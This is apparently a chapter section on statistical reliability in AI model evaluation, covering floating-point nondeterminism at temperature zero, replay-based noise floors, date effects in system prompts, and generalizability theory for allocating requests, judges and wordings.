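At temperature zero, identical raw scores produce identical text, but the scores themselves can vary slightly because computers round the results of their sums. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 10.0 and four numbers of 0.04. If it starts with 10.0, the first step gives 10.04, which it rounds to 10.0, and the other three steps also change nothing. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and the final step gives 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2:

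(((10.0 + 0.04) + 0.04) + 0.04) + 0.04 → 10.0

10.0 + (((0.04 + 0.04) + 0.04) + 0.04) → 10.2

If this sum is the raw score for "yes", and the raw score for "no" is 10.1, the model answers "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second. Real processors use binary numbers, but they round in a similar way.

This does not yet explain why the order of addition would change between two identical requests. The programs that perform a language model's calculations on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, normally add numbers in a fixed order. When the AI company Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. Its September 2025 engineering article, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, argues that the common explanation, that a GPU has many cores working at once and combines their results in whatever order they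 finish, is mostly wrong.

That order can depend on the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. With a large batch, a kernel can give each sum to a single core, which adds the numbers in order. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine their partial results. In the example above, a core that adds all five numbers in turn gets 10.0. If one core holds the 10.0 and another adds the four small numbers, the combined result is 10.2.

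A server that received the same set of requests again would therefore produce the same replies. But an evaluator controls only their own requests, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that varying load is the main reason nearly all endpoints give inconsistent replies at temperature zero.

To see how far a small numerical difference can spread, the company asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight as "New York City". The model was then continuing two different texts, and later close choices between tokens split the replies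 further.

The company repeated the experiment with *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. Providers have a reason not to use these kernels, because they are slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the usual software generated 1,000 replies in 26 seconds, while the faster of two batch-invariant versions took 42 seconds.

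### How to measure a noise floor

An outside evaluator cannot choose the kernels or see the load, but can measure the resulting disagreement by replaying the same requests:

1. Freeze the requests, including every setting, and save the exact text sent with a hash of it.
2. Decide what counts as agreement and how to treat malformed replies before sending anything.
3. Send the whole set several times in one day, in separate test windows some hours apart.
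4. Do the same on at least one other day.
5. Keep every reply, including failures and replies that disagree with the rest.
6. Compare each window with every other, keeping pairs from the same day apart from pairs that span two days.

For *n* requests, the agreement between windows *j* and *k* is

*A*(*j*, *k*) = (number of requests with matching replies in *j* and *k*) / *n*

and the disagreement is 1 − *A*(*j*, *k*). The evaluator then takes the median agreement of the same-day pairs and subtracts the median of the cross-day pairs. A difference *d* near zero means that waiting a day adds nothing to the disagreement already present within an afternoon. A large positive *d* means that something varies from one day to the next.

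Zhu and Zhang used this design with 100 requests, five windows a day and two days. The ten windows give 20 same-day pairs and 25 cross-day pairs. They decided in advance to treat a difference below 0.03 as within the noise floor and a difference of 0.10 or more as a systematic effect of the day.

The sampling unit is the window, and there are only ten. The 45 comparisons are not independent, because each window appears in nine of them. If the server were very busy during one window, a fifth of the comparisons would show low agreement for that reason. The 1,000 replies are not independent either, because requests sent in the same few minutes meet similar conditions on the server.

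Zhu and Zhang calculated their intervals accordingly, by repeatedly drawing whole windows at random from those they had and recalculating the medians. They also used a check that needs fewer assumptions. There are 252 ways to divide ten windows into two groups of five, and the evaluator can calculate *d* for each. If the day matters, the real division into days should give a larger difference than most of the others.

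An evaluator should also check that the windows are actually separate. Zhu and Zhang abandoned one attempt after 618 requests because a fault in their scheduling program had let two windows start about ten minutes apart instead of two hours. They kept the files but excluded them from the analysis.

### Replays within a day and across days

Zhu and Zhang adopted this design after misinterpreting the results of a simpler one, the comparison from the previous section in which 78 of 100 rankings matched. They had sent requests to a dated snapshot of Qwen3.7-Plus at temperature zero, then repeated them at least 24 hours later. Of the 22 rankings that changed, half differed by one swap of two neighbouring solutions, and the rest by between 2 and 11 such swaps. Zhu and Zhang at first called this "overnight drift", which suggested that the provider had changed something between the two days.

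Replaying the same 100 requests in ten windows did not support that explanation. Median agreement was 0.805 between tests on the same day and 0.800 between tests on different days. Same-day pairs ranged from 0.73 to 0.83, so the original figure of 0.78 was within the normal range for a single day. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the medians ran from −0.03 to 0.04. Of the 252 ways to divide the windows, 98 per cent gave a difference at least as large as the real one. The 1,000 requests cost about three yuan, less than half a US dollar.

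Two days are a small sample, so Zhu and Zhang ran the test again on five days between 14 and 26 August 2026, with 2,500 requests. The medians were 0.815 within a day and 0.810 across days, and the interval for the difference narrowed to between −0.01 and 0.03. But the same-day medians for the five days were 0.825, 0.780, 0.800, 0.820 and 0.825, a spread larger than their limit of 0.03. Nothing they recorded beforehand distinguished the second day from the others. An evaluator therefore cannot plan to test on a good day, and a noise floor measured on a single day could be several points too high or too low for the next.

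The test of four providers from the previous section, which also used five windows on each of two days, gave similar results.

| Model | Median agreement within a day | Same-day minus cross-day median |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.879 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.850 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.775 | −0.005 |
| Mistral Small | 0.740 | 0.000 |

No provider came close to exact repetition, and none showed more disagreement across days than within a day. The table does not rank the providers' servers, because disagreement also depends on the model. Even on the same server, a tiny numerical disturbance will change the order of two solutions if the model rates them almost equally, but not if it rates one clearly higher. The Qwen endpoint's median also varied over the three rounds, from 0.805 to 0.815 to 0.775, so a difference of a few points between two providers may not last.

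Identical replies can still be unusable. For one request, DeepSeek's endpoint returned the ranking in the wrong format in all ten windows, with exactly the same text each time. The median of 0.879 excludes that reply. Under a stricter rule that counts it as a disagreement, the median falls to 0.870.

These tests all use the same ranking task and cover at most five days per round. Within those limits, they show why a next-day replay alone is poor evidence of a change. An evaluator who finds 22 mismatches in a next-day replay also needs to know how many a replay on the first evening would have found.

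### When the day does matter

Other endpoints may behave in the opposite way. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a snapshot of GPT-5.1 on three sets of multiple-choice questions, running each set twice a day from 3 to 9 December 2025, at temperature zero and with reasoning turned off. The two scores from the same day were always identical, but scores from different days varied by up to 4 per cent on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions.

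They attribute this to the current date, which OpenAI's server adds to the system prompt, so the text that reaches the model changes at midnight even if the evaluator's request is byte-for-byte identical. To test this, they ran nine open-weight models with each date in 2024 in the system prompt and held everything else fixed. On multiple-choice questions that did not depend on the date, the gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model writes out its working, the gap averaged 7.8 points and reached 14.4 for one model. No date was consistently good or bad across models, or across questions for the same model.

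These gaps are between the two most extreme dates in a year, so two ordinary days will usually differ by less. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the standard deviation over the year was 0.78 per cent of the mean score. Varying the batch size between 1 and 128 gave 0.61 per cent. The experiment with open-weight models shows that the date alone can change a score. The cause is less certain for GPT-5.1, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could not hold the date fixed on OpenAI's servers while everything else varied.

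In the replay procedure, therefore, higher agreement within a day than across days does not prove that the provider updated the model. An evaluator can ask the endpoint for today's date in a new conversation without tools. A correct answer suggests that the prompt contains the date, and the evaluator should then record the date with the results. When the evaluator controls the whole prompt, as with a self-hosted model, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date or, failing that, keeping it constant and reporting it.

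### A self-hosted model, quiet and under load

Varying load is a plausible cause of the disagreement within a day, but an outside evaluator cannot control a provider's load to test this, so Zhu and Zhang ran an open-weight model on their own hardware, with the serving software in batch-invariant mode. They sent it the same 100 ranking requests one at a time, in five passes, with nothing else running. They then repeated the test while eight streams of other requests kept the server busy.

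| Condition | Agreement, well-formed replies only | Agreement, malformed replies counted as disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet server | 0.987 | 0.928 |
| Server under load | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Among well-formed replies, disagreement rose from 1.28 to 10.75 per cent, a factor of 8.4. The figures in the last column are lower because some of the model's replies were not valid rankings. Under either rule, the quiet server gave much steadier results than the busy one, whose disagreement rate was within or close to the range of the commercial endpoints.

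Load alone thus produced this much disagreement on one model, with one set of software and one type of GPU, but it may not be the cause at the four providers. A provider might also spread requests over servers with different hardware or over slightly different deployments, and the replies would look much the same from outside. Zhu and Zhang say they cannot separate these possibilities with their data.

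The result is also hard to reconcile with the 1,000 identical replies that Thinking Machines Lab obtained. If every calculation had been batch-invariant, the extra requests should not have changed the rankings. Perhaps the software's batch-invariant mode did not cover every operation on that hardware, or load affected the replies in some other way. The two tests used different models, software and prompts, and Zhu and Zhang had no record of the GPU's driver version, so the published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Evaluators who host their own model would do better to replay the requests under the load expected in use than to rely on a setting meant to guarantee identical results.

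### Earlier and later measurements

Researchers documented the problem before they could explain it well. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five now-old models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, running each ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Longer replies tended to be less stable, which makes sense if each additional token brings another chance of a near-tie between possible tokens. When the researchers ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its replies were identical every time.

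Their abstract also gives a much larger figure, a gap of up to 70 per cent between the best and worst possible performance. Each of these scores combines all ten runs, so the gap is not a difference between two runs. The best possible score counts a question as correct if any run answered it correctly, and the worst possible score counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. For the Mixtral model on college mathematics, the scores were 75 and 3 per cent, but no single run had to come near either.

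In the preprint *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) divided the number of different texts that a model produced by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the average was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, which ran on OpenAI's servers, and 0.09 for a small Llama model that ran locally. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 0.99 for both. Nicholson interprets 0.24 as different output about a quarter of the time, but the fraction doesn't show how often two runs differ, because that also depends on how often each text appears. For example, seven different texts in 30 runs give a fraction of 0.23. Two runs chosen at random would differ 37 per cent of the time if one text appeared 24 times and the other six once each, but 89 per cent of the time if the seven texts were about equally common.

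The measure never reaches zero either, because 30 identical replies still score 1/30, or 0.03. Nicholson's comparison is also weak evidence about hosted and local systems in general, because it uses two different models and the preprint describes the local one as Llama 3.1 in one place and Llama 3 in another.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a more interpretable unit. They ask what temperature would make an ideal system, free of numerical noise, vary as much as the real one does at temperature zero. If *Tₙ*(*I*) is that equivalent temperature under server conditions *I*, the background temperature is its average over the conditions that occur:

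*T*_bg = E[*Tₙ*(*I*)]

If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the formula in the first section implies that at 0.05 the software would choose "no" only about once in 3,300 times. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, it would choose "no" 31 per cent of the time. A background temperature of 0.05 would have almost no effect on clear choices but make very close ones unpredictable, which is roughly what rounding errors do.

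No ideal system exists, so Messina and Scotta used a small model on their own hardware as a reference. They had it answer 200 questions 32 times each at each of several temperatures, with at most 32 tokens per answer. For each question they calculated the share of answers identical to the most common one. They then put the same questions to GPT-4.1 nano 100 times each at temperature zero and looked for the temperature at which the reference model's shares were distributed most similarly. The closest temperature was 0.05 with one reference model and 0.10 with another, so they reported the average, 0.075.

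They repeated the procedure for three other models with only 30 questions. The estimates were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4. The zero means that, for each question, all 100 answers were identical. Longer answers might still have differed. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, all 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, so a test that stopped at 32 tokens would have found no variation there either. Another weakness is that the estimate depends on the reference model, and changing that model doubled the estimate for GPT-4.1 nano. Background temperature usefully describes the noise in familiar terms, but an evaluator comparing two endpoints would do better to replay the relevant requests on both.

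### Whether different wording changes the score

Much of this disagreement may not matter. A sensible scorer would accept either "Queens, New York" or "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that a company using a model in its business software need not make every call repeatable, so long as the variation does not change the official state of the process that uses it.

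Some evidence supports the objection. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The researchers could not set its temperature, so they ran the task three times. The success rate was close to 96 per cent each time, although the test cases themselves could differ. Atil and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement, and found that the answers were usually much more stable than the text around them. These are their results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few solved examples:

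| Task | Questions with ten identical texts | Questions with ten identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Humorous edits of names | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

In the second row, an evaluator comparing the text of the replies would have found that it varied on every question, even though the answers varied on very few. Answers are not always this stable. In the last row, GPT-4o chose different options in at least two of its ten runs on half of the mathematics questions.

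Rounding differences can affect reasoning models more, because an early one may send a long chain of reasoning in another direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports differences of up to 9 per cent in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in response length for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, even though the software always chose the most probable token. The researchers deliberately varied the number and type of GPUs and the batch size, so 9 per cent is the largest difference they found for that model across set-ups, not the difference a user of one endpoint should expect between two runs.

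A test score can also stay nearly the same between two runs when many answers change. Suppose that *b* questions change from right to wrong and *c* change from wrong to right. The score changes by *c* − *b*, but the runs disagree on *b* + *c* questions. With *b* = 12 and *c* = 10 on a test of 100 questions, the score falls by only two points while the marks on 22 questions change. Someone comparing average accuracy may reasonably ignore this, but it matters if the model is used to decide on individual job applications, because 22 out of 100 applicants would receive a different decision on another run.

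The objection's success therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to claim, and the noise floor should refer to the same quantity as the claim. For the essay test, that quantity is the difference between two percentages, so how often two reviews match word for word is irrelevant. The June evaluator sent each version of every essay five times at a temperature of 1. If they had done each run on a different day, they could have calculated the difference separately for each day. Suppose the results were 21.0, 18.5, 23.0, 19.5 and 20.0 points, which average 20.4. The largest gap between two days would then be 4.5 points, including the effect of deliberate sampling, and December's 9 points would lie well outside the June range. Five days in one week would still provide little evidence about variation over six months, and the December test might fall on an unusual day, so the second evaluator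 should also spread the repeated test over several days.

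## Separating the sources of variation and choosing a sample

An evaluator with a budget of 2,000 requests has to divide them among days, repeated runs, questions and ways of wording the request. The best division depends on how much each of these adds to the variation in scores. Educational psychologists developed a method for this decades ago, because exam marks also depend on the questions, the marker and the day.

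### A single error term

Classical test theory treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E*:

*X* = *T* + *E*

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines the "true score" as the average of the observed scores over replications of the test. Despite its name, the true score therefore includes any bias that recurs in every replication, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

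When several systems take the same test, and their errors are unrelated to their true scores, reliability in test theory's narrower sense becomes a coefficient:

reliability = σ²(*T*) / [σ²(*T*) + σ²(*E*)]

If the true scores of some systems have a standard deviation of 6 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability is 36/45, or 0.8. If the evaluator gives the same test to a group of similar systems, whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the reliability falls to 4/13, or about 0.31, even though the test's errors are no larger. Reliability has no meaning for a single system, because there are no differences between systems to detect. In that case the evaluator reports the standard deviation of the errors, called the standard error of measurement.

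The size of the error depends on what counts as a replication. Lee and Harris write that no definition is always correct and that the investigator has to choose one that suits the intended use of the scores. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether applicants to a degree programme would keep the same rank order with other questions on another day, but calculates a reliability coefficient from a single sitting. The coefficient probably overstates reliability because the calculation ignores the day as a source of error. An evaluator makes the same mistake by running a benchmark on one afternoon and making a claim about the whole month.

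A coefficient from one sitting may also reveal little about the marker. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short science answers against checklists of ten elements. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct marks. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20, a common measure of how well the parts of a test agree with each other, was 0.5223 for Haiku's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect marker would have produced almost the same figure as Haiku, so 0.52 does not measure Haiku's reliability. The match was partly a coincidence, because Haiku's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. But in simulations with the error rate held at 4.72 per cent, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by varying only how much the answers differed in quality. Comparing Haiku's marks with the correct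 ones was more informative, since it showed that Haiku accepted 10.4 per cent of the missing elements and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those present.

### Dividing the error

Generalizability theory replaces the single error term with several. Its founding text is Cronbach and colleagues' *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). A *facet* is a kind of condition that could have been different, such as the question or the marker. Researchers estimate a variance component for each facet and each combination of facets.

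Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives an invented example in which each person *p* writes an essay on each topic *t* and each rater *r* marks every essay. The model for a mark is

*X*(*ptr*) = μ + ν(*p*) + ν(*t*) + ν(*r*) + ν(*pt*) + ν(*pr*) + ν(*tr*) + ν(*ptr*)

Here μ is the overall average and each ν is a departure from it. A severe rater has a negative ν(*r*), which lowers everyone's marks equally. The interaction term ν(*pr*) covers cases such as a generally severe rater who likes one person's style. The last term contains whatever remains. In AI evaluation, the "person" is a system and the "rater" is a judge.

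The investigator first estimates the components from a pilot, called a generalizability study. The second step, a decision study, uses them to predict the error of a planned test. Brennan's plan has three topics and two raters, so the calculation divides each component by the number of conditions it averages over:

| Source | Variance of a single mark | Variance after averaging | Relative error | Absolute error |
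|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Topic | 0.06 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| Rater | 0.02 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Person × topic | 0.15 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Person × rater | 0.04 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Topic × rater | 0.00 | 0.00 | No | Yes |
| Remainder | 0.12 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |

Relative error matters for ranking people. Severe raters and hard topics don't contribute to it, because they affect everyone's mark by the same amount. Absolute error matters when the mark itself has to be right, for instance when a candidate must reach 60 per cent to pass, and it includes severity and difficulty. In the example the variances are 0.09 and 0.12. Each gives its own coefficient:

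generalizability coefficient = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.74

index of dependability = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.12) ≈ 0.68

Researchers need the absolute error to claim that a model refuses between 70 and 80 per cent of certain requests, but only the relative error to claim that it refuses more often than another model, provided both models face the same requests and the same judge. If a strict judge marks one model and a lenient judge marks the other, the difference in severity becomes part of the measured difference between the models.

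The theory also requires the evaluator to decide which differences count as error. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed leaderboards for AI agents, in which software called a scaffold gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 for combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone, calculated from the same scores. If a model does well with only one scaffold, that advantage is a real benefit to a company buying the combination, but it is error for a researcher who wants to know which model is better.

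### Dividing 2,000 requests

The following example, with invented figures, concerns the average score of one system that answers about 70 per cent of questions correctly. The score is a proportion between 0 and 1, and a pilot has produced these variance components:

| Source | Variance component | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Items (the individual questions) | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Runs within items | 0.06 | 0.24 |
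| Wordings of the instructions | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Days | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The evaluator wants to generalise to similar questions, other wordings and other days, so all four contribute to the error. With *n* items, *w* wordings, *d* days and *N* replies in total, and ignoring interactions, the standard error of the average score is

√[0.15/*n* + 0.06/*N* + 0.0004/*w* + 0.0001/*d*]

All of the plans below use a single day:

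| Plan | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one wording, one run | 200 | 0.039 |
| 200 items, one wording, ten runs | 2,000 | 0.036 |
| 200 items, five wordings, two runs of each | 2,000 | 0.031 |
| 200 items, 40 in each of five wordings, one run | 200 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 items, two wordings, one run of each | 2,000 | 0.022 |

In the first plan, the items contribute 0.00075 to the variance of the average, the runs 0.00030, the wording 0.00040 and the day 0.00010. Running each item ten times cuts the runs' contribution to 0.00003 but leaves the rest unchanged, so 1,800 extra requests reduce the standard error by less than a tenth. The third plan also has ten replies per item, but it cuts the wording's contribution to 0.00008 as well.

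The wording matters so much, even though its variance component is 150 times smaller than that of the runs, because its effect doesn't average out. The random variation in 200 separate replies largely cancels out in the average. But if all 200 follow the same instructions, and those instructions happen to lower the score by two points, the average is two points too low however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

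The fourth plan exploits this by giving each wording to a different fifth of the items. With a tenth of the requests, it is slightly more precise than ten runs of one wording. But because each wording is used with different items, the evaluator gets only a rough idea of how much the wordings themselves differ. The fifth plan is the most precise because the items are the largest source of error, but it requires 1,000 good items, which may cost more to write than the requests cost to send.

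Interactions between questions and wordings would probably strengthen the case for using several wordings. If one set of instructions makes some questions harder and others easier, using five wordings will partly average out that effect for each question, but running one wording ten times won't.

The best plan can depend on the claim being made. If the evaluator only wants to know how the system performs on these 200 questions, the item term disappears, and the first three standard errors fall to 0.028, 0.023 and 0.014. The five-wording plan is then twice as precise as the cheapest one.

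The estimates of the components are uncertain, especially for facets with few conditions. Sending each of 200 items twice gives 200 pairs of replies for estimating the run component, but testing on five days gives only five daily averages for estimating the day component. Even if these averages are normally distributed and contain no other noise, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation between days runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If the true day component were 0.0008 instead of 0.0001, the standard error of the five-wording plan would be 0.041, and only testing on more days would reduce it much. It is therefore sensible to repeat the planning calculation with larger values for the least certain components.

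### Mixed models and simple averages

The calculation above assumes a tidy design, in which every item has the same number of runs. Real data are often uneven, and scores that are only right or wrong behave awkwardly near 0 and 100 per cent. The generalised linear mixed models in NIST's publication AI 800-3 address both problems. A simple version for one system models the log odds of a correct answer to item *i* as

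ln[*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)] = *a* + *u*ᵢ, with *u*ᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

The *fixed effect* *a* is the system's general level. The *random effects* *u*ᵢ make some items easier and others harder, and their variance σ² measures how much items differ. "Mixed" means the formula has both kinds of effect. An evaluator can add systems, topics or wordings to the formula and convert the result back into an expected percentage.

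The model assumes that the items' difficulties roughly follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale and that replies are independent after accounting for the listed effects. The second assumption fails if one question nearly duplicates another or a server fault spoils an entire run. Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data as well as on their 22 models. NIST says the approach's advantage in precision depends on the model being well specified, and that such models offer some ways to check their assumptions.

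Such a model can also help decide whether to repeat questions. NIST compares two tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", on which a set of language models averaged about 83 per cent. On the first, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their performance varied more between questions. With a fixed budget, adding new questions would therefore be more useful for "Penguins in a Table", while repeated runs would help more on "Formal Fallacies".

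*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's framework, uses a Bayesian form of these models for data with several levels, such as runs within questions, questions within subjects and subjects within domains. The evaluator states in advance which values are plausible, as a *prior*, and the software combines the prior with the data to produce a range of probable values. The model *partially pools* the estimates, meaning that it moves each group's estimate towards those of related groups, and moves it further when the group has little data. If a system passes four of five tasks in one domain but about half in similar domains, the estimate for that domain will lie between 50 and 80 per cent. With 400 passes in 500 tasks, the estimate would stay close to 80 per cent.

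One HiBayES example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, which solved about 47 per cent of 1,257 coding items and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging all the items gives roughly 78 per cent, because most of them test reasoning. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domain scores. Part of this difference depends on what "overall" is chosen to mean, since an evaluator could also weight the domains equally by averaging the two percentages.

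The uncertainty of that overall figure is harder to establish, because two domains provide little information about how much domains in general differ. The prior therefore has more influence. In this example, it puts about 95 per cent probability on the standard deviation between domains being below 0.2 in log odds, although the two observed domains are about 1.8 apart. It therefore matters here to examine what the prior implies before fitting the model, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend. They also check the computation by running it from four separate starting points and confirming that the results agree.

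In another example, several AI models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, about ten times each. On most tasks, a model either always passed or always failed. A *beta-binomial* distribution, which gives each task its own probability of success and allows many of these to be near 0 or 1, fitted the results better than an ordinary binomial. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends this approach with a mixture of such distributions, and reports that estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80. It also uses the method to estimate, from limited data, how much performance varies between prompt templates.

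A simple average is often enough. If an evaluator tests one system on several hundred independent questions, runs each question the same number of times, and wants only the system's mean score on similar questions, they can average the runs for each question and use the usual standard error. A mixed model is more useful when some groups have few results, the design is uneven, or the evaluator wants to know where the variation comes from. Luettgau and colleagues give 20 to 30 results per group as a rule of thumb for the simpler methods. A system with deterministic output needs no statistics if the claims are only about the fixed set of questions, although their flowchart for choosing a method does not include this condition.

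A statistical model cannot make up for a condition that was never tested. If every request used the same wording, the data contain no information about how other wordings would have performed, and a Bayesian estimate of the variation due to wording would only return the prior.

### A limit to what more questions can achieve

When a model judge scores open-ended answers, the judge becomes another facet. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, September 2026), a single-author preprint, set out to measure how much this matters. The study covered 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations), which answered questions from three public sets, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Most of the systems also answered a fourth set of questions, which Anand had selected for producing large differences between systems. Nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, producing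 about 350,000 judgements.

With *n* questions, *J* judges and *R* runs of each judgement, the relative error variance for a system's average score is

σ²(δ) = σ²(*sq*)/*n* + σ²(*sj*)/*J* + σ²(*sqj*)/(*nJ*) + σ²(*e*)/(*nJR*)

where *s* stands for systems, *q* for questions and *j* for judges. The component σ²(*sj*) measures how far judges disagree about which systems are better, after allowing for some judges being stricter in general. Its term does not contain *n*. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, all the other terms vanish and the reliability approaches

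σ²(*s*) / [σ²(*s*) + σ²(*sj*)]

This is the highest reliability a single judge can reach. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge, so Anand based the main conclusions on the other six. The last column shows how many of those judges are needed for a reliability of 0.8, a conventional threshold, with 30 questions and three runs.

| Questions | Limit, all nine judges | Limit, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
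|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Anand's selection | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1 |

Given enough questions, three of the four sets could reach 0.8 with a single current judge. MT-Bench falls 0.002 short, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so it's unclear from this study whether adding questions could bring it to 0.8. The algebra implies that a limit exists, but how high it is depends on the judges. Anand notes that the number of questions needed rises steeply near the limit, so a precise figure such as "860 questions" means little there.

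Anand's advice to add judges before questions needs qualifying, because having too few questions also limits reliability, however many judges are used. In the nine-judge analysis of MT-Bench, σ²(*s*) was 0.044 and σ²(*sq*) was 0.286. With 30 questions, even an unlimited number of judges would raise the reliability only to about 0.82, which is why Anand calculates that 30 questions would need 25 judges to reach 0.8. By the same formula, 120 questions would need only about four. Anand's own calculations for MT-Bench also favour increasing both as the number of judgements per system grows. With a single run in each case, the best design was 30 questions and four judges for 120 judgements, and 108 questions and ten judges for 1,080.

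Changing the scoring method achieved more than either. Anand replaced the general 0–5 instructions with MT-Bench's own, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for some subjects. On matched data from eight judges, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798. In a smaller test, judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The limit was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000, based on 11 systems), and one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators should present each pair in both orders.

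Stored replies nearly ruined the measurement of run noise. At first, the service through which Anand sent requests returned an identical copy of an earlier reply for 99.8 per cent of the repeated judgements, which made the judges appear perfectly consistent. Identifiers attached to the replies exposed the fault, which is another reason to save everything an endpoint returns.

High reliability also doesn't mean the judges are right. On SummEval, a set of article summaries that experts had rated, Anand expanded the test from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges. Reliability rose from 0.711 to 0.959, while the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

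Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit for agents, with scaffolds in place of judges. Even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Most of the benchmarks had just two scaffolds, so these estimates are rough. For ranking models across many kinds of task, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine in full cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each, for $8,144 in total, would give a reliability of about 0.71.

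### Are days, wordings and models random samples?

These calculations treat the tested days, wordings and judges as random samples from a larger population, which they almost never are. Evaluators test on the days they have free, use whatever wordings occur to them and choose judges they can afford. It is also unclear what "all possible wordings" would include. Brennan admits that the assumption of random sampling is "seldom if ever literally true" but considers it a useful idealisation in most circumstances.

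An evaluator can make the wordings a random sample by defining a set of possible wordings and drawing from it at random. For example, four openings, five versions of the instruction and three answer formats give 60 combinations, from which a program can draw ten. The standard error then refers to a population that someone else can inspect. This population is artificial, and if the claim is about ordinary users, a random sample of their actual requests would be better. Five paraphrases by one author will probably be too similar and make the variation due to wording look smaller than it is.

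Days are harder to sample because they come in order. An evaluator can test on ten random days in June and generalise to the whole of June, but no sample of June days represents July if the provider replaces the model on 1 July.

The assumption is weakest for models. A few companies make most of the usable judges, and models from one company tend to behave alike. Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much between model families as within them, after adjusting for how they used the scale. Six judges from one company therefore provide less evidence than six independent judges would. The table above also shows how much the result depends on which judges the evaluator includes in the population.

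Treating judges as fixed is often more honest. This means naming them, reporting their results separately and claiming nothing about other judges. The statistics look better because the claim is narrower. When Brennan treats the three essay topics as fixed, the generalizability coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 with the same data. But readers usually want the broader claim. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* observes that people report a score on particular items because they expect it to generalise.

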